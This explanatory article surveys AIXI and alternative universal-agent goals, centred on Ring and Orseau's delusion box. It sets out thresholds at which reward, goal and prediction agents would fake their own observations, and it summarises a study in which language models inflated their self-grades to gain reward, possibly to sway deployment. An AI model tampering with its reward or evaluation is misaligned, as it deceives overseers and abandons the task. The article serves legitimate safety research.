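# Knowledge-seeking and survival agents as alternatives to reward-maximizing AIXI

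## Universal agents with a replaceable goal

AIXI is a mathematical model of an artificial agent with unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to define what an ideally intelligent agent would do in a world it initially knows almost nothing about. After each action, the agent receives information and a numerical reward. It works out which worlds could have produced what it has seen so far, then picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. AIXI and its variants are universal agents, meaning idealized agents that plan over every environment a computer program could produce.

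A reward-maximizing agent that can control its own inputs can feed itself the maximum reward and leave the intended task undone, a failure called reward hijacking or wireheading. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared the reward maximizer with universal agents that have other goals, including one that seeks knowledge and one that only tries to keep its own code intact. They concluded that only the knowledge seeker behaves as intended. It might still be unsafe, since an agent might gather resources, remove threats or run destructive experiments to learn or survive.

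### From observations to hypotheses

At each step, the agent outputs an action and the environment then returns an observation. An observation is everything the environment sends at that step, for example a camera image, and includes any reward. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far.

A hypothesis about the environment is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. A program is consistent with the history if, given the actions the agent took, it outputs exactly the observations that arrived. Endlessly many programs pass that test at any moment. One of them might reproduce the past hundred steps and carry on in the same way, while a longer one reproduces the same hundred steps and then does something quite different. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, takes his way of handling them from two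 old principles, Epicurus's advice to discard no hypothesis that fits the facts and Ockham's preference for the simplest. AIXI keeps every consistent program and gives a program of length ℓ bits a prior weight of 2 to the power −ℓ. One extra bit halves the weight. (The same number is the chance of writing that exact program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.)

The agent learns by eliminating programs that contradict its observations. Suppose three programs remain, with lengths of 3, 4 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Scaled to sum to one, the weights become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the shortest program outputs 0 as the next observation and the other two output 1, the agent expects 0 with probability 4/7 and 1 with probability 3/7. This prediction, the average over all hypotheses weighted by their current probabilities, is called the mixture. If the agent then observes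 1, the shortest program is eliminated and the other two have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

Some hypotheses give odds instead of a single answer. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a survey of this family of agents, write the update for that case as

$$w_\nu \leftarrow w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)}$$

where $w_\nu$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu$, $\nu(o)$ is the probability it gave to the observation that arrived, and $\xi(o)$ is the mixture's probability for the same observation. This is Bayes' rule, and under it a hypothesis gains weight when it predicted the observation better than the mixture did. Take a coin that is either fair or two-headed, with weight 1/2 on each. The mixture gives heads a probability of 3/4. After one head, the two-headed hypothesis rises to 2/3 and the fair one falls to 1/3. A single tail would send the two-headed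 hypothesis to zero, which is crossing out again.

### AIXI's rule

To choose an action, AIXI considers every observation that could follow it, the best action after each of those, and so on to the end of its life. It weights each of these possible futures by the mixture and takes the action whose futures hold the most reward on average. In Hutter's one-line version, here with the reward $r_k$ counted as part of the observation $o_k$:

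$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1\dots o_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $k$ is the current step, $m$ is the last step, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs program $q$ on the agent's actions. The rightmost sum adds up the prior weights of all programs that would produce a particular stream of observations, and the agent uses it to predict. The square bracket contains the total reward in that stream. The agent chooses its own actions but has to average over the environment's responses, so the maximums and sums alternate in the order the actions and responses occur.

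AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent collects more expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with simple ones counting for more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Orseau, explains this definition. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

### The goal as a free part

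Reward enters the formula in one place only, the square bracket, and nothing in the rest of the machinery depends on it. Ring and Orseau therefore put two functions there. The utility function $u$ scores a history, and the horizon function $w$ fixes how much the utility at each future step counts. At current step $t$, the value of a history $h$, and of that history extended by an action $a$, are

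$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_a v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_o \rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

where $|h|$ is the length of the history and $\rho(o\mid ha)$ is the mixture's probability that observation $o$ comes next. By the first line, a history is worth its own utility, scaled by how much that step counts, plus the value of the best next action. By the second, an action is worth the average of what may follow it. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

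AIXI is the special case in which $\rho$ is built from the weights $2^{-\ell}$, $u$ is the latest reward, and $w$ is 1 for a fixed number of steps ahead and 0 after that. Any other choice of $u$ gives an agent that learns and plans just as well but has a different goal. In *AIXIjs*, an online demonstration of these agents, Aslanides calls the general version a utility agent. The horizon function $w$ deserves as much attention as the utility function, because an agent whose utility counts only at one distant step will tolerate any utility, however low, at the steps before it.

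The agents share a prior and plan in the same way, so any difference in their behaviour must come from the goal or the horizon. This makes the template useful for comparing goals.

### Uncertainty in bits

"Learn about the world" is a usable goal only if learning can be measured, and the usual measures come from information theory. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of surprise, and entropy is the average surprise. Each side of a fair coin carries 1 bit, so a toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32, so the entropy is about 0.47 bits. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

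The same measure applies to beliefs. An agent that gives equal weight to two environments has 1 bit of uncertainty about which one it is in. This is different from uncertainty about the next observation. An agent that is sure a coin is fair has nothing left to learn about the coin but still faces 1 bit of entropy at every toss. A related quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of one probability distribution from another, is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes of the first with a code designed for the second.

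### Why study an agent that nobody can build?

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because doing so requires the output of every possible program. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and there is no general way to tell which ones will. Hutter treats AIXI as more a definition than an algorithm. He describes it as only limit-computable, meaning that a procedure can approach AIXI's choices but can never confirm that it has reached them.

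Ring and Orseau accept this because only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, which helps in reasoning about the limits of computable ones. Genewein and colleagues likewise use AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence, and they compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine. Hutter reports that one cut-down version of AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues grant that the theory of universal agents is not the main driver of modern AI, so applying its results to real systems requires further argument. The idealization is useful for studying goals because unlimited computing power rules out lack of computing time as a cause of misbehavior.

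The other idealization, which is harder to excuse, is that the agent stands outside its environment. It sends actions to the environment and receives observations, but nothing in the environment can affect the computation that chooses the actions. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau called this dualism, after the separation of mind and body. Such an agent can still predict that a falling anvil will destroy its body, as long as its sensors and limbs count as part of the environment. Orseau considered the assumption fairly safe as long as the "brain" cannot break, age or be affected by heat or drugs. Software on an ordinary computer has no such protection, and Orseau expected future general AI systems to face a huge number of attempts to modify them.

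The separation is also built into AIXI's mathematics. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so, as Genewein and colleagues point out, none of those hypotheses can contain AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that belong to the world they reason about. Ring and Orseau loosened the separation more modestly, first letting the agent alter its own inputs and then letting the environment rewrite the agent's code.

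### Two complaints about reward

Orseau had reasons unrelated to hijacking for wanting another goal. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) first objects that rewards have to come from some "teacher" who defines the task, so AIXI is not a fully autonomous agent. Hutter's own example supports this objection. He imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain whose reward combines its battery level and bodily condition with rewards and punishments from teachers, and he adds that without a teacher to guide it at the start, the robot would run out of battery. A designer who needs a machine for assigned tasks may not mind this dependence on a teacher.

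The second complaint is about exploration. Trying an unfamiliar action usually means giving up reward now for a chance of more later, and AIXI does this only when the mixture predicts that the later reward will make up for the loss. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a numerical example in which a simplified agent puts half its prior on one model of the world and spreads the other half over an endless list of alternatives with shrinking weights. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as one a step earlier. This agent has to explore early on, but if it explores at step 100 and gets no reward, another attempt is so unlikely to succeed that it is not worth the reward forgone.

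The formal standard here is asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's performance to converge to the best achievable from its situation at the time. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets a weak version, which lets the agent keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough. As Lattimore and Hutter (2011) recount in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can meet the weak version.

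Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable way of discounting future rewards, no agent achieves the strong version across all deterministic computable environments. The proof relies on pairs of worlds like these. In the first, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, so an agent that converges to optimal play must at some point stop making long runs of "down". The second is identical up to that point, but a long enough unbroken run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent receives the same observations in both worlds, so in the second it keeps collecting 1/2 and never finds the 1. The weak version, which AIXI fails, is achievable in the same class of environments under the common scheme in which each reward counts a fixed fraction of the one before. The agent that achieves it is incomputable and resembles AIXI with extra exploration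 added.

A bad prior makes things much worse. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the "dogmatic prior", which makes the agent nearly certain that deviating from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. If that policy yields enough reward, AIXI always follows it, even when better options exist. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, adds that such a prior can keep a Bayesian agent from exploring at all.

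Genewein and colleagues describe the same behaviour more favourably, saying that AIXI explores when exploring is useful and naturally stops once it is certain enough. Both descriptions are accurate. AIXI stops at the right moment according to its own mixture, but it may have stopped too soon for the world it is actually in. It cannot find this out, because the evidence would come only from the action it no longer takes.

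Orseau's remedy was to make exploration the agent's goal, so that it gives up nothing by exploring. Ring and Orseau compared this knowledge-seeking agent with four others, all versions of the same universal agent with different goals.

| Agent | What it wants | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (AIXI is one example) | As much reward as possible | A fixed number of steps ahead, all equally |
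| Goal | To receive, once, observations that meet a fixed description | All steps, each counting half as much as the one before |
| Prediction | To guess its next observation correctly as often as possible | A fixed number of steps ahead, all equally |
| Knowledge | To have ruled out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can | One step only, a fixed distance ahead |
| Survival | To keep its own code as it was at the start | A fixed number of steps ahead, all equally |

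## The delusion box and which agents use it

A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward without hitting anything, but the robot will soon discover that turning in circles earns it as much reward. Ring and Orseau start from this example and then consider a shortcut that would work for almost any task, in which the agent changes what its sensors report. They think an intelligent agent in the real world would probably find a way to do this, because every input passes through its immediate surroundings, over which it has a great deal of control. A delusion box is their name for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

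### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world the designers care about, and at each step $t$ it produces a true observation $o^e_t$. The box sits between this world and the agent, and turns the true observation into the one the agent receives:

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is a computer program that the agent writes. Every action therefore consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. The box initially runs a program that changes nothing.

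Suppose a robot observes a camera image and a reward of 0.2. If it programs the delusion box to replace the reward with 1, it receives the same image and a reward of 1. If it programs the box to show a finished bridge, it sees one whatever is in front of the camera. A robot can also create a delusion box without a separate device, by reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward or by taping a photograph over its lens.

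Two simplifications make the box more attractive than tampering would usually be. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nobody there can react to it. The agent also sends the program and its ordinary action at the same time, so it never has to give up a turn to use the box.

The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box like any other regularity. Ring and Orseau also assume that it has already explored enough to assign the box's existence as high a probability as their argument requires. This is a strong assumption, because AIXI can stop exploring too early. A reward agent that never discovered the box would never use it, but few designers would want to rely on that.

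Concern about AIXI's reward channel predates the delusion box. In *Re: Structure of AI*, a message to a mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) objected that AIXI has "a reward channel riveted to the input channel", which he considered a broken design for an AI meant to be friendly to people. He added that AIXI, if built, would kill itself or its user. A LessWrong wiki entry by Dixon-Luinenburg and AlexMennen (2013) credits him with the fuller argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. The entry cites a posting in the archive of SL4, another mailing list. Ring and Orseau later stated the problem in a way that let the goal vary, so they could ask whether the problem came from reward or from having a goal at all.

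### The reward agent

Ring and Orseau's Statement 1 is that the reward agent will use the box. Its reward is part of its observation, so a one-line program can replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Only doubt that the box exists could stop the agent from using it, and they calculate how much doubt is enough.

Let $P$ be the agent's probability that there is a box, and let $r$ be the reward it expects per step if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at worst 0 when it does not, so the attempt is worth at least $P$. If it leaves the box alone, it gets $r$ in a world with a box. For a world without one, Ring and Orseau allow it the full reward of 1, the most that any world can pay. Ordinary work is then worth at most $Pr+(1-P)$, which equals $1-P(1-r)$. The agent must therefore have switched to the box by the time

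$$P>1-P(1-r),\quad\text{that is,}\quad P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With an expected reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. With 0.9, it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The more reward an agent expects from ordinary work, the more certain it needs to be before it switches, and only an agent that expects a perfect reward has no reason to switch.

These thresholds are upper limits, because assuming a reward of 1 in a world without a box favors ordinary work. The agent could well switch much earlier. If ordinary work yields a reward of $r$ in both kinds of world, the agent switches once $P$ exceeds $r$, which lowers the two thresholds to 0.5 and 0.9.

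The calculation also leaves out how little the agent loses by finding out. Suppose an agent looks 100 steps ahead, expects 0.5 per step from ordinary work, and can settle the question with one attempt. If the attempt fails, the agent loses 0.5. If it succeeds, the agent gets 100 over the whole period, compared with 50 from ordinary work. The attempt is therefore worth making once $P$ is above roughly 1 percent.

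Hutter had considered whether AIXI might hack its own reward feedback. He expected it to resist where the reward served survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. Ring and Orseau also compare the reward agent to a drug user, but they point out that, unlike a drug user, the agent keeps its ability to reason. It can also still receive information from the world, because it needs to overwrite only the reward and can let the rest of the observation through. At this stage of their analysis, nothing can alter the agent's code either, so it loses nothing by using the box.

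The agent could continue its task, since its ordinary action still reaches the inner environment. But its reward no longer depends on the task, so it has no reason to do the task well.

Greater intelligence does not stop an agent from using the box. A Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Ring and Orseau note that it would use the box too. The machine measures improvement by its existing utility function, and using the box increases that utility.

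### A test on language models

Developers increasingly use language models to judge their own output during training, which may let the models influence their own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests what happens when they can. The paper uses "wireheading" only for interference with the measurement of reward, and treats it as a special case of reward hacking. Its example of reward hacking in the wider sense is a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. The distinction is not sharp, because the gripper also got its reward by controlling what the camera saw.

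Africa and Ting first prove a result for an agent whose reward depends only on its observations. Suppose the agent can manipulate the measurement in every state and always receives the maximum reward of 1 by doing so, while every task-focused action brings an expected reward of at most some number $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1. The agent then does better by manipulating the measurement, however much it cares about the future. If it chooses a task action now, it loses at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ in expected reward, even if it manipulates at every later step. This is close to Ring and Orseau's case with $P=1$, where their threshold is met whenever $r$ is below 1.

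Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. An external measure scored each answer. For summaries, this was ROUGE, which counts overlap with a reference text. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, training made outputs more likely if their reward was above a running average.

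The training had three versions. In the Control version, the model answered and received the external score as its reward. In the Honest version, it also graded its own answer on a scale from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the Selfgrade version, the grade was the reward. The Honest and Selfgrade versions used the same prompts, so any difference in grading between them should come from the link to reward.

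On summarization, the reward of the Selfgrade Llama model rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Under Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summarization, it was about 0.92 with Selfgrade and about 0.55 in the Honest version, where inflating the grade did not raise the reward. More than half of the gap on this task is therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so.

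The effect was smaller where right and wrong answers were clear. Selfgrade inflation on film reviews was about 0.20, and the Honest models showed almost no inflation, or graded themselves too low, on reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that the expected reward from trying is lower on an ambiguous task, which makes the certain reward from a high self-grade more attractive early in training.

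Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. That seems doubtful, because in the Selfgrade version a correct answer earned nothing. A simpler explanation is that the model could already do much of the arithmetic before training, and training did not particularly discourage correct answers.

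The experiment is decent evidence that training will exploit an open reward channel in a real system, but weaker evidence that a model would go looking for one. The researchers built the channel and asked for the grade at every round, so the models only had to drift towards higher numbers. They could have done this without understanding why higher numbers earned more reward. Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two fairly small models and a very simple form of tampering. They also warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, since it could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

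### Fake goals and easy predictions

A goal-seeking agent, which pursues a definite achievement instead of reward, has the same problem if it judges the achievement by its observations. If its goal is to see a finished bridge, the delusion box can satisfy it with a picture of one. Ring and Orseau claim in their Statement 2 that this agent will also use the box.

How soon it does so depends on the time it would save. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let $l$ be the number of actions needed to achieve it without the box. Since the value of success halves with every step of delay, using the box is worth at least $P\cdot2^{-n}$, while the ordinary route is worth at most $2^{-l}$, and the agent uses the box no later than when

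$$P>2^{\,n-l}$$

If one picture of a bridge satisfies the goal and building the bridge takes 11 actions, the threshold for the probability that a box exists is 2 to the power −10, or about 0.1 percent. It is this low largely because each step of delay halves the value. If each step reduced the value by 1 percent instead, the threshold would be about 90 percent. A more patient agent would switch to the box later, but a picture of a bridge would still count as success, so the agent would use the box once it had explored enough to be nearly certain that it existed.

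Statement 3 is that the prediction seeker uses the box rather than studying the world, even though good predictions usually require understanding. The argument depends on how many mistakes the agent has to make before it knows enough.

The agent always guesses the observation that is most probable under its mixture. If there are only two possible observations, a wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the agent makes roughly $-\log_2 w$ mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis of prior weight $w$. A complicated world might have a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, so the agent would make about a thousand mistakes before settling on it. The claim "this world has a delusion box" covers many possible worlds, and if their combined weight is 1/1000, about ten mistakes are enough. On this rough count, the agent becomes confident that it has a box long before it understands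 the world behind it. Once worlds with a box hold more than half the weight, the agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, because true observations could still cause errors.

This outcome is worse than the reward agent's because a row of zeros replaces the whole observation, so the prediction seeker no longer sees anything of the inner environment. The goal seeker has the same problem whenever its goal concerns everything it observes. Ring and Orseau think these two agents, which blind themselves to the real world, resemble human drug users more closely than the reward agent does.

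Ring and Orseau attribute all three failures to the same flaw. Each agent is interested only in some inner value that the environment normally helps to produce, not in the environment itself. A designer might still get such an agent to work as intended, but Ring and Orseau expect this to take a great deal of effort in a world as complex as ours.

### Why the knowledge seeker leaves the box alone

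The knowledge seeker's utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the hypotheses still consistent with its history $h$. This agent is almost the reverse of the prediction seeker, because it gains most when an observation violates its expectations.

For example, suppose a knowledge-seeking agent has four possible worlds left, each with a prior weight of 1/8, so its utility is −1/2. All four contain a working delusion box. In two of them the next true observation is 0, and in the other two it is 1. If the agent programs the box to output 1, it observes a 1, which is consistent with all four worlds, so none is eliminated and its utility stays at −1/2. If it doesn't use the box, either observation eliminates two worlds and raises its utility to −1/4.

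Ring and Orseau make the same argument for the general case. Output that the agent has programmed itself cannot reduce the remaining weight below the combined weight of all worlds with a box. Observations of the inner environment can reduce it further, towards the weight of the one true world. They therefore conclude in Statement 4 that the optimal knowledge seeker "will not consistently use the delusion box".

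The argument rules out only programs that destroy information. If the agent told the box to swap every 0 and 1, it would still eliminate two of the four worlds, because it could work out the true observation from the false one. It would learn as much as it would by leaving the box alone.

Two years later, in the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau made the point more generally. He said that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", whereas rewards easily can. A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from observing what it put into the environment itself, because it already knows what is there. A reward agent values a reward of 1 the same whether a teacher sent it or the agent wrote it.

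The claim depends on what "knowledge" means. Orseau warned that a designer might wrongly take knowledge-seeking to mean learning to predict all possible futures. An agent with that goal might jump into a trap, a state it can never leave, where its observations would be the same whatever it did. It would then predict everything that could still happen to it. Orseau said his knowledge seeker gives no value to such a move, because its utility comes from eliminating hypotheses and a stream of identical observations eliminates very few.

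He also suggested, though he was not completely sure, that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal with this protection against faking. Hibbard (2014) in effect disagrees, because he holds that an agent can avoid self-delusion if its utility depends on its model of the world.

### What Statement 4 leaves open

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because they did not think all of them were rigorous enough to be called theorems and proofs. This matters little for the first three statements, since the agents' incentive to use the delusion box is clear and the exact threshold is unimportant. Statement 4 needs more care because it is about what an agent will not do, and the whole case for the knowledge-seeking agent depends on it.

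The claim is also about the optimal knowledge seeker, an unusual agent that already knows the true environment and plans with that knowledge, but whose utility still comes from the original prior, as if it knew nothing. It therefore chooses actions that would teach the most to an agent starting from that prior. A real learner does start from the prior, without knowing the true environment. Ring and Orseau write that they expect the learning agent to behave similarly, and more generally that each of their learning agents should approach its optimal version in the long run. Orseau later told Muehlhauser that his separate 2011 paper on the knowledge seeker included a convergence proof, but the agent works only in deterministic environments.

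A learning agent has a good reason to use the box at least once, which is to test whether it exists. If half of the remaining weight belongs to worlds with a working box, the program "output 1" is as informative as any other experiment with two equally likely outcomes. The agent may also use the box again later, because some of the endless hypotheses it considers describe a box that works for every program tried so far and fails on the next. These hypotheses tend to be complicated and so have little weight, which means the agent should rarely use the box while there is something better to investigate. The word "consistently" in Statement 4 allows for these occasional uses.

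In a simple, deterministic world, a knowledge-seeking agent could eventually eliminate every hypothesis that its actions can distinguish from the truth. From then on, watching the inner environment and watching a row of zeros would have the same value. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking the first action in a fixed ordering, so the ordering would decide whether the agent used the box. The knowledge seeker's lack of interest in the box therefore lasts only while it has something left to learn, though it is unlikely to run out soon in a world as rich as the real one.

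The most serious gap concerns computing power. Orseau's explanation is that the agent already knows what it would put into the environment. That is true of a universal agent, which can work out the output of any program before giving it to the box. Ring and Orseau do not discuss agents with limited computing power, but their argument does not seem to apply to such agents. A person can write a program that prints the billionth digit of pi without knowing the digit, and an agent with limited computing power could load the same program into its box and be surprised by the result.

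Whether this counts as delusion depends on the program. An agent that uses the box to compute digits of pi gains real mathematical knowledge, although it has stopped observing the world. A pseudorandom number generator is a harder case. It is a short program, but its endless output looks random to anyone who cannot carry out the calculation. If a bounded agent measured its learning by how badly its predictions failed, the generator would give it high utility at every step but teach it almost nothing.

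The designer could try to give credit only for what the agent learns about the inner environment. The agent would then have to distinguish surprises about the world from surprises about its own calculations. A universal agent never has to do this because its calculations never surprise it. Unlimited computing power does not remove every such problem, though. Orseau conceded to Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

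## Two measures of knowledge and what they lead an agent to learn

The 2011 knowledge seeker can mistake noise for information because its utility measures how improbable an observation was, even if the observation taught the agent nothing. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced this measure with the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about its environment. The two measures agree in a world without randomness, but in a world with randomness the 2011 agent may watch a source of noise, such as a detuned television, for its whole life, while the 2013 agent ignores it.

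### Utility from improbable observations

The entropy-seeking agent gets more utility from an observation the less probable its mixture found it. Orseau proposed two versions, Square and Shannon, which Aslanides writes as

$$u_{\text{Square}}(o)=-\xi(o)\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(o)=-\log_2\xi(o)$$

Here $\xi(o)$ is the probability the mixture assigned to observation $o$ just before it arrived. If that probability was 1/2, the Square agent gets −1/2 and the Shannon agent gets 1 bit. If it was 1/8, they get −1/8 and 3 bits.

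The agent has to choose an action before it knows what it will observe, so it compares averages:

$$-\sum_o \xi(o)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sum_o \xi(o)\log_2\xi(o)$$

The first average is a quantity related to entropy that uses squared probabilities, and the second is the Shannon entropy of the next observation. Both are highest when many outcomes are equally likely. With $n$ such outcomes, the Square average is $-1/n$ and the Shannon average is $\log_2 n$ bits. Going from 4 outcomes to 1,024 therefore raises the Square average from −0.25 to about −0.001 and the Shannon average from 2 bits to 10. Square utility cannot exceed zero, while Shannon utility has no maximum.

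A Shannon agent that averages correctly is drawn to sources with a great many different outcomes, and only weakly to a single rare event. The Shannon utility of an event grows as it becomes rarer, but the chance of getting that utility shrinks faster. No single outcome can add more than about 0.53 bits to the average.

Ring and Orseau's version scores the whole history by the prior weight of the hypotheses still consistent with it. The Shannon version measures the reduction in this weight one step at a time, in bits. After three observations that each had probability 1/2, the consistent hypotheses hold 1/8 of the original weight, and the Shannon utilities add up to $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits.

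### Why the score works only without noise

In a deterministic environment, the probability the mixture assigns to an observation is the share of the weight held by hypotheses that predict it. The observation rules out the other hypotheses, so the share of the weight it eliminates is exactly one minus its probability. An observation with a probability of 1/8 eliminates 7/8 of the weight, and one with a probability of 1 eliminates nothing.

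This breaks down once a hypothesis can give odds. The mixture's probability is

$$\xi(o)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(o)$$

and, as Aslanides points out, it can lie between 0 and 1 for two different reasons. The agent may be uncertain which hypothesis is true, so that no single $w_\nu$ equals 1. Or the world itself may be noisy, so that even the true hypothesis gives the observation a probability $\nu(o)$ somewhere between 0 and 1. The entropy seeker's utility depends only on $\xi(o)$ and ignores the difference.

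A little algebra separates the two sources. Replace the $\xi(o)$ in front of the logarithm with the sum above, then write $-\log\xi$ as $\log(\nu/\xi)-\log\nu$. The result is

$$\text{Ent}(\xi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\text{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)+\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\text{Ent}(\nu)$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits per observation that the mixture needs when $\nu$ is true. The first sum comes from disagreement between hypotheses. The second is the noise that would remain, on average, even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. In a deterministic world the second sum is zero, and all entropy is disagreement.

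A detuned television is the opposite case. Once the agent knows that the picture is random, all its hypotheses make the same prediction, so the first sum is zero. The second sum is very large because the screen can show so many patterns. Aslanides describes how someone could deliberately trap an entropy seeker with a noise generator. If the generator has so many possible outputs that each is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring, the agent has no reason to leave.

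The argument that a knowledge seeker would avoid the delusion box does not apply here, because nobody can predict the noise on the screen. Orseau concedes that this amounts to self-delusion, which seems right to the extent that the agent keeps receiving high utility after its model of the world has stopped improving.

### Utility from a fall in uncertainty

The information-seeking agent, which Orseau and colleagues call KL-KSA, gets its utility from changes in its beliefs. Its uncertainty is the entropy of the weights, written $\text{Ent}(w)$, and the information gain from an observation is the amount by which that entropy falls:

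$$\text{IG}(o)=\text{Ent}(w)-\text{Ent}(w(\cdot\mid o))$$

Here $w(\cdot\mid o)$ denotes the weights after the agent updates them on $o$. Noise does not distract the agent, because once it knows that the television is random, another random picture does not change the weights.

To plan, the agent needs the average gain it can expect from an action. Aslanides derives this step by step. Written out in full, the average is

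$$\sum_o\xi(o)\Big[\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid o)\log_2 w(\nu\mid o)-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)\Big]$$

By Bayes' rule, $w(\nu\mid o)=w(\nu)\,\nu(o)/\xi(o)$. Substituting this for the first $w(\nu\mid o)$ cancels the $\xi(o)$ outside the bracket. The second part of the bracket does not depend on $o$, and each hypothesis's probabilities $\nu(o)$ sum to 1, so both parts fit under the same sums:

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_o\nu(o)\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid o)}{w(\nu)}$$

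Bayes' rule also says that the fraction inside the logarithm equals $\nu(o)/\xi(o)$. The inner sum is therefore the divergence of $\nu$ from the mixture, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{IG}]=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\text{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

This is the first of the two sums that make up the entropy seeker's average, so the information seeker values what the entropy seeker values, minus the noise. An action is informative only if the hypotheses disagree about its result, so even an action with a random result is worthless if they all assign that result the same probabilities. For plans of several steps, the formula stays the same but $o$ stands for the whole sequence of observations up to the agent's horizon.

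The expected gain is never negative, but the gain from a particular observation can be. Suppose an agent assigns 90 percent probability to hypothesis A and 10 percent to B, so its uncertainty is 0.47 bits. It runs a test that comes out positive 10 percent of the time if A is true and 90 percent of the time if B is true. A positive result makes the two hypotheses equally likely, so uncertainty rises to 1 bit and the agent's utility for that step is about −0.53. A negative result makes A almost 99 percent likely and gains the agent about 0.37 bits. The probability of a negative result is 0.82, so the expected gain is about 0.21 bits.

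This score penalizes the agent for discovering that it was too confident, which may seem perverse. A designer could instead score the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, which is never negative and gives the positive result 0.74 bits. Averaged over the possible results, the two scores are equal, so an agent that maximizes expected utility makes the same choices with either.

### One choice for both agents

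Suppose an agent thinks two hypotheses are equally likely and can take one of three actions. The first is a decisive test that outputs 0 if one hypothesis is true and 1 if the other is. The second is flipping two fair coins, which have nothing to do with either hypothesis. The third is a weak test that outputs 1 with 75 percent probability under one hypothesis and 25 percent under the other.

| Action | Entropy of the result | Part due to noise | Expected information gain |
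|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive test | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two coin flips | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Weak test | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |

The Shannon and Square agents both flip the coins. The Square agent's average is −1/4 for the coins and −1/2 for either test. Without the coins, both entropy seekers are indifferent between the two tests, even though one settles the question and the other provides little evidence about it. The information seeker picks the decisive test, or the weak test if the only alternative is the coins.

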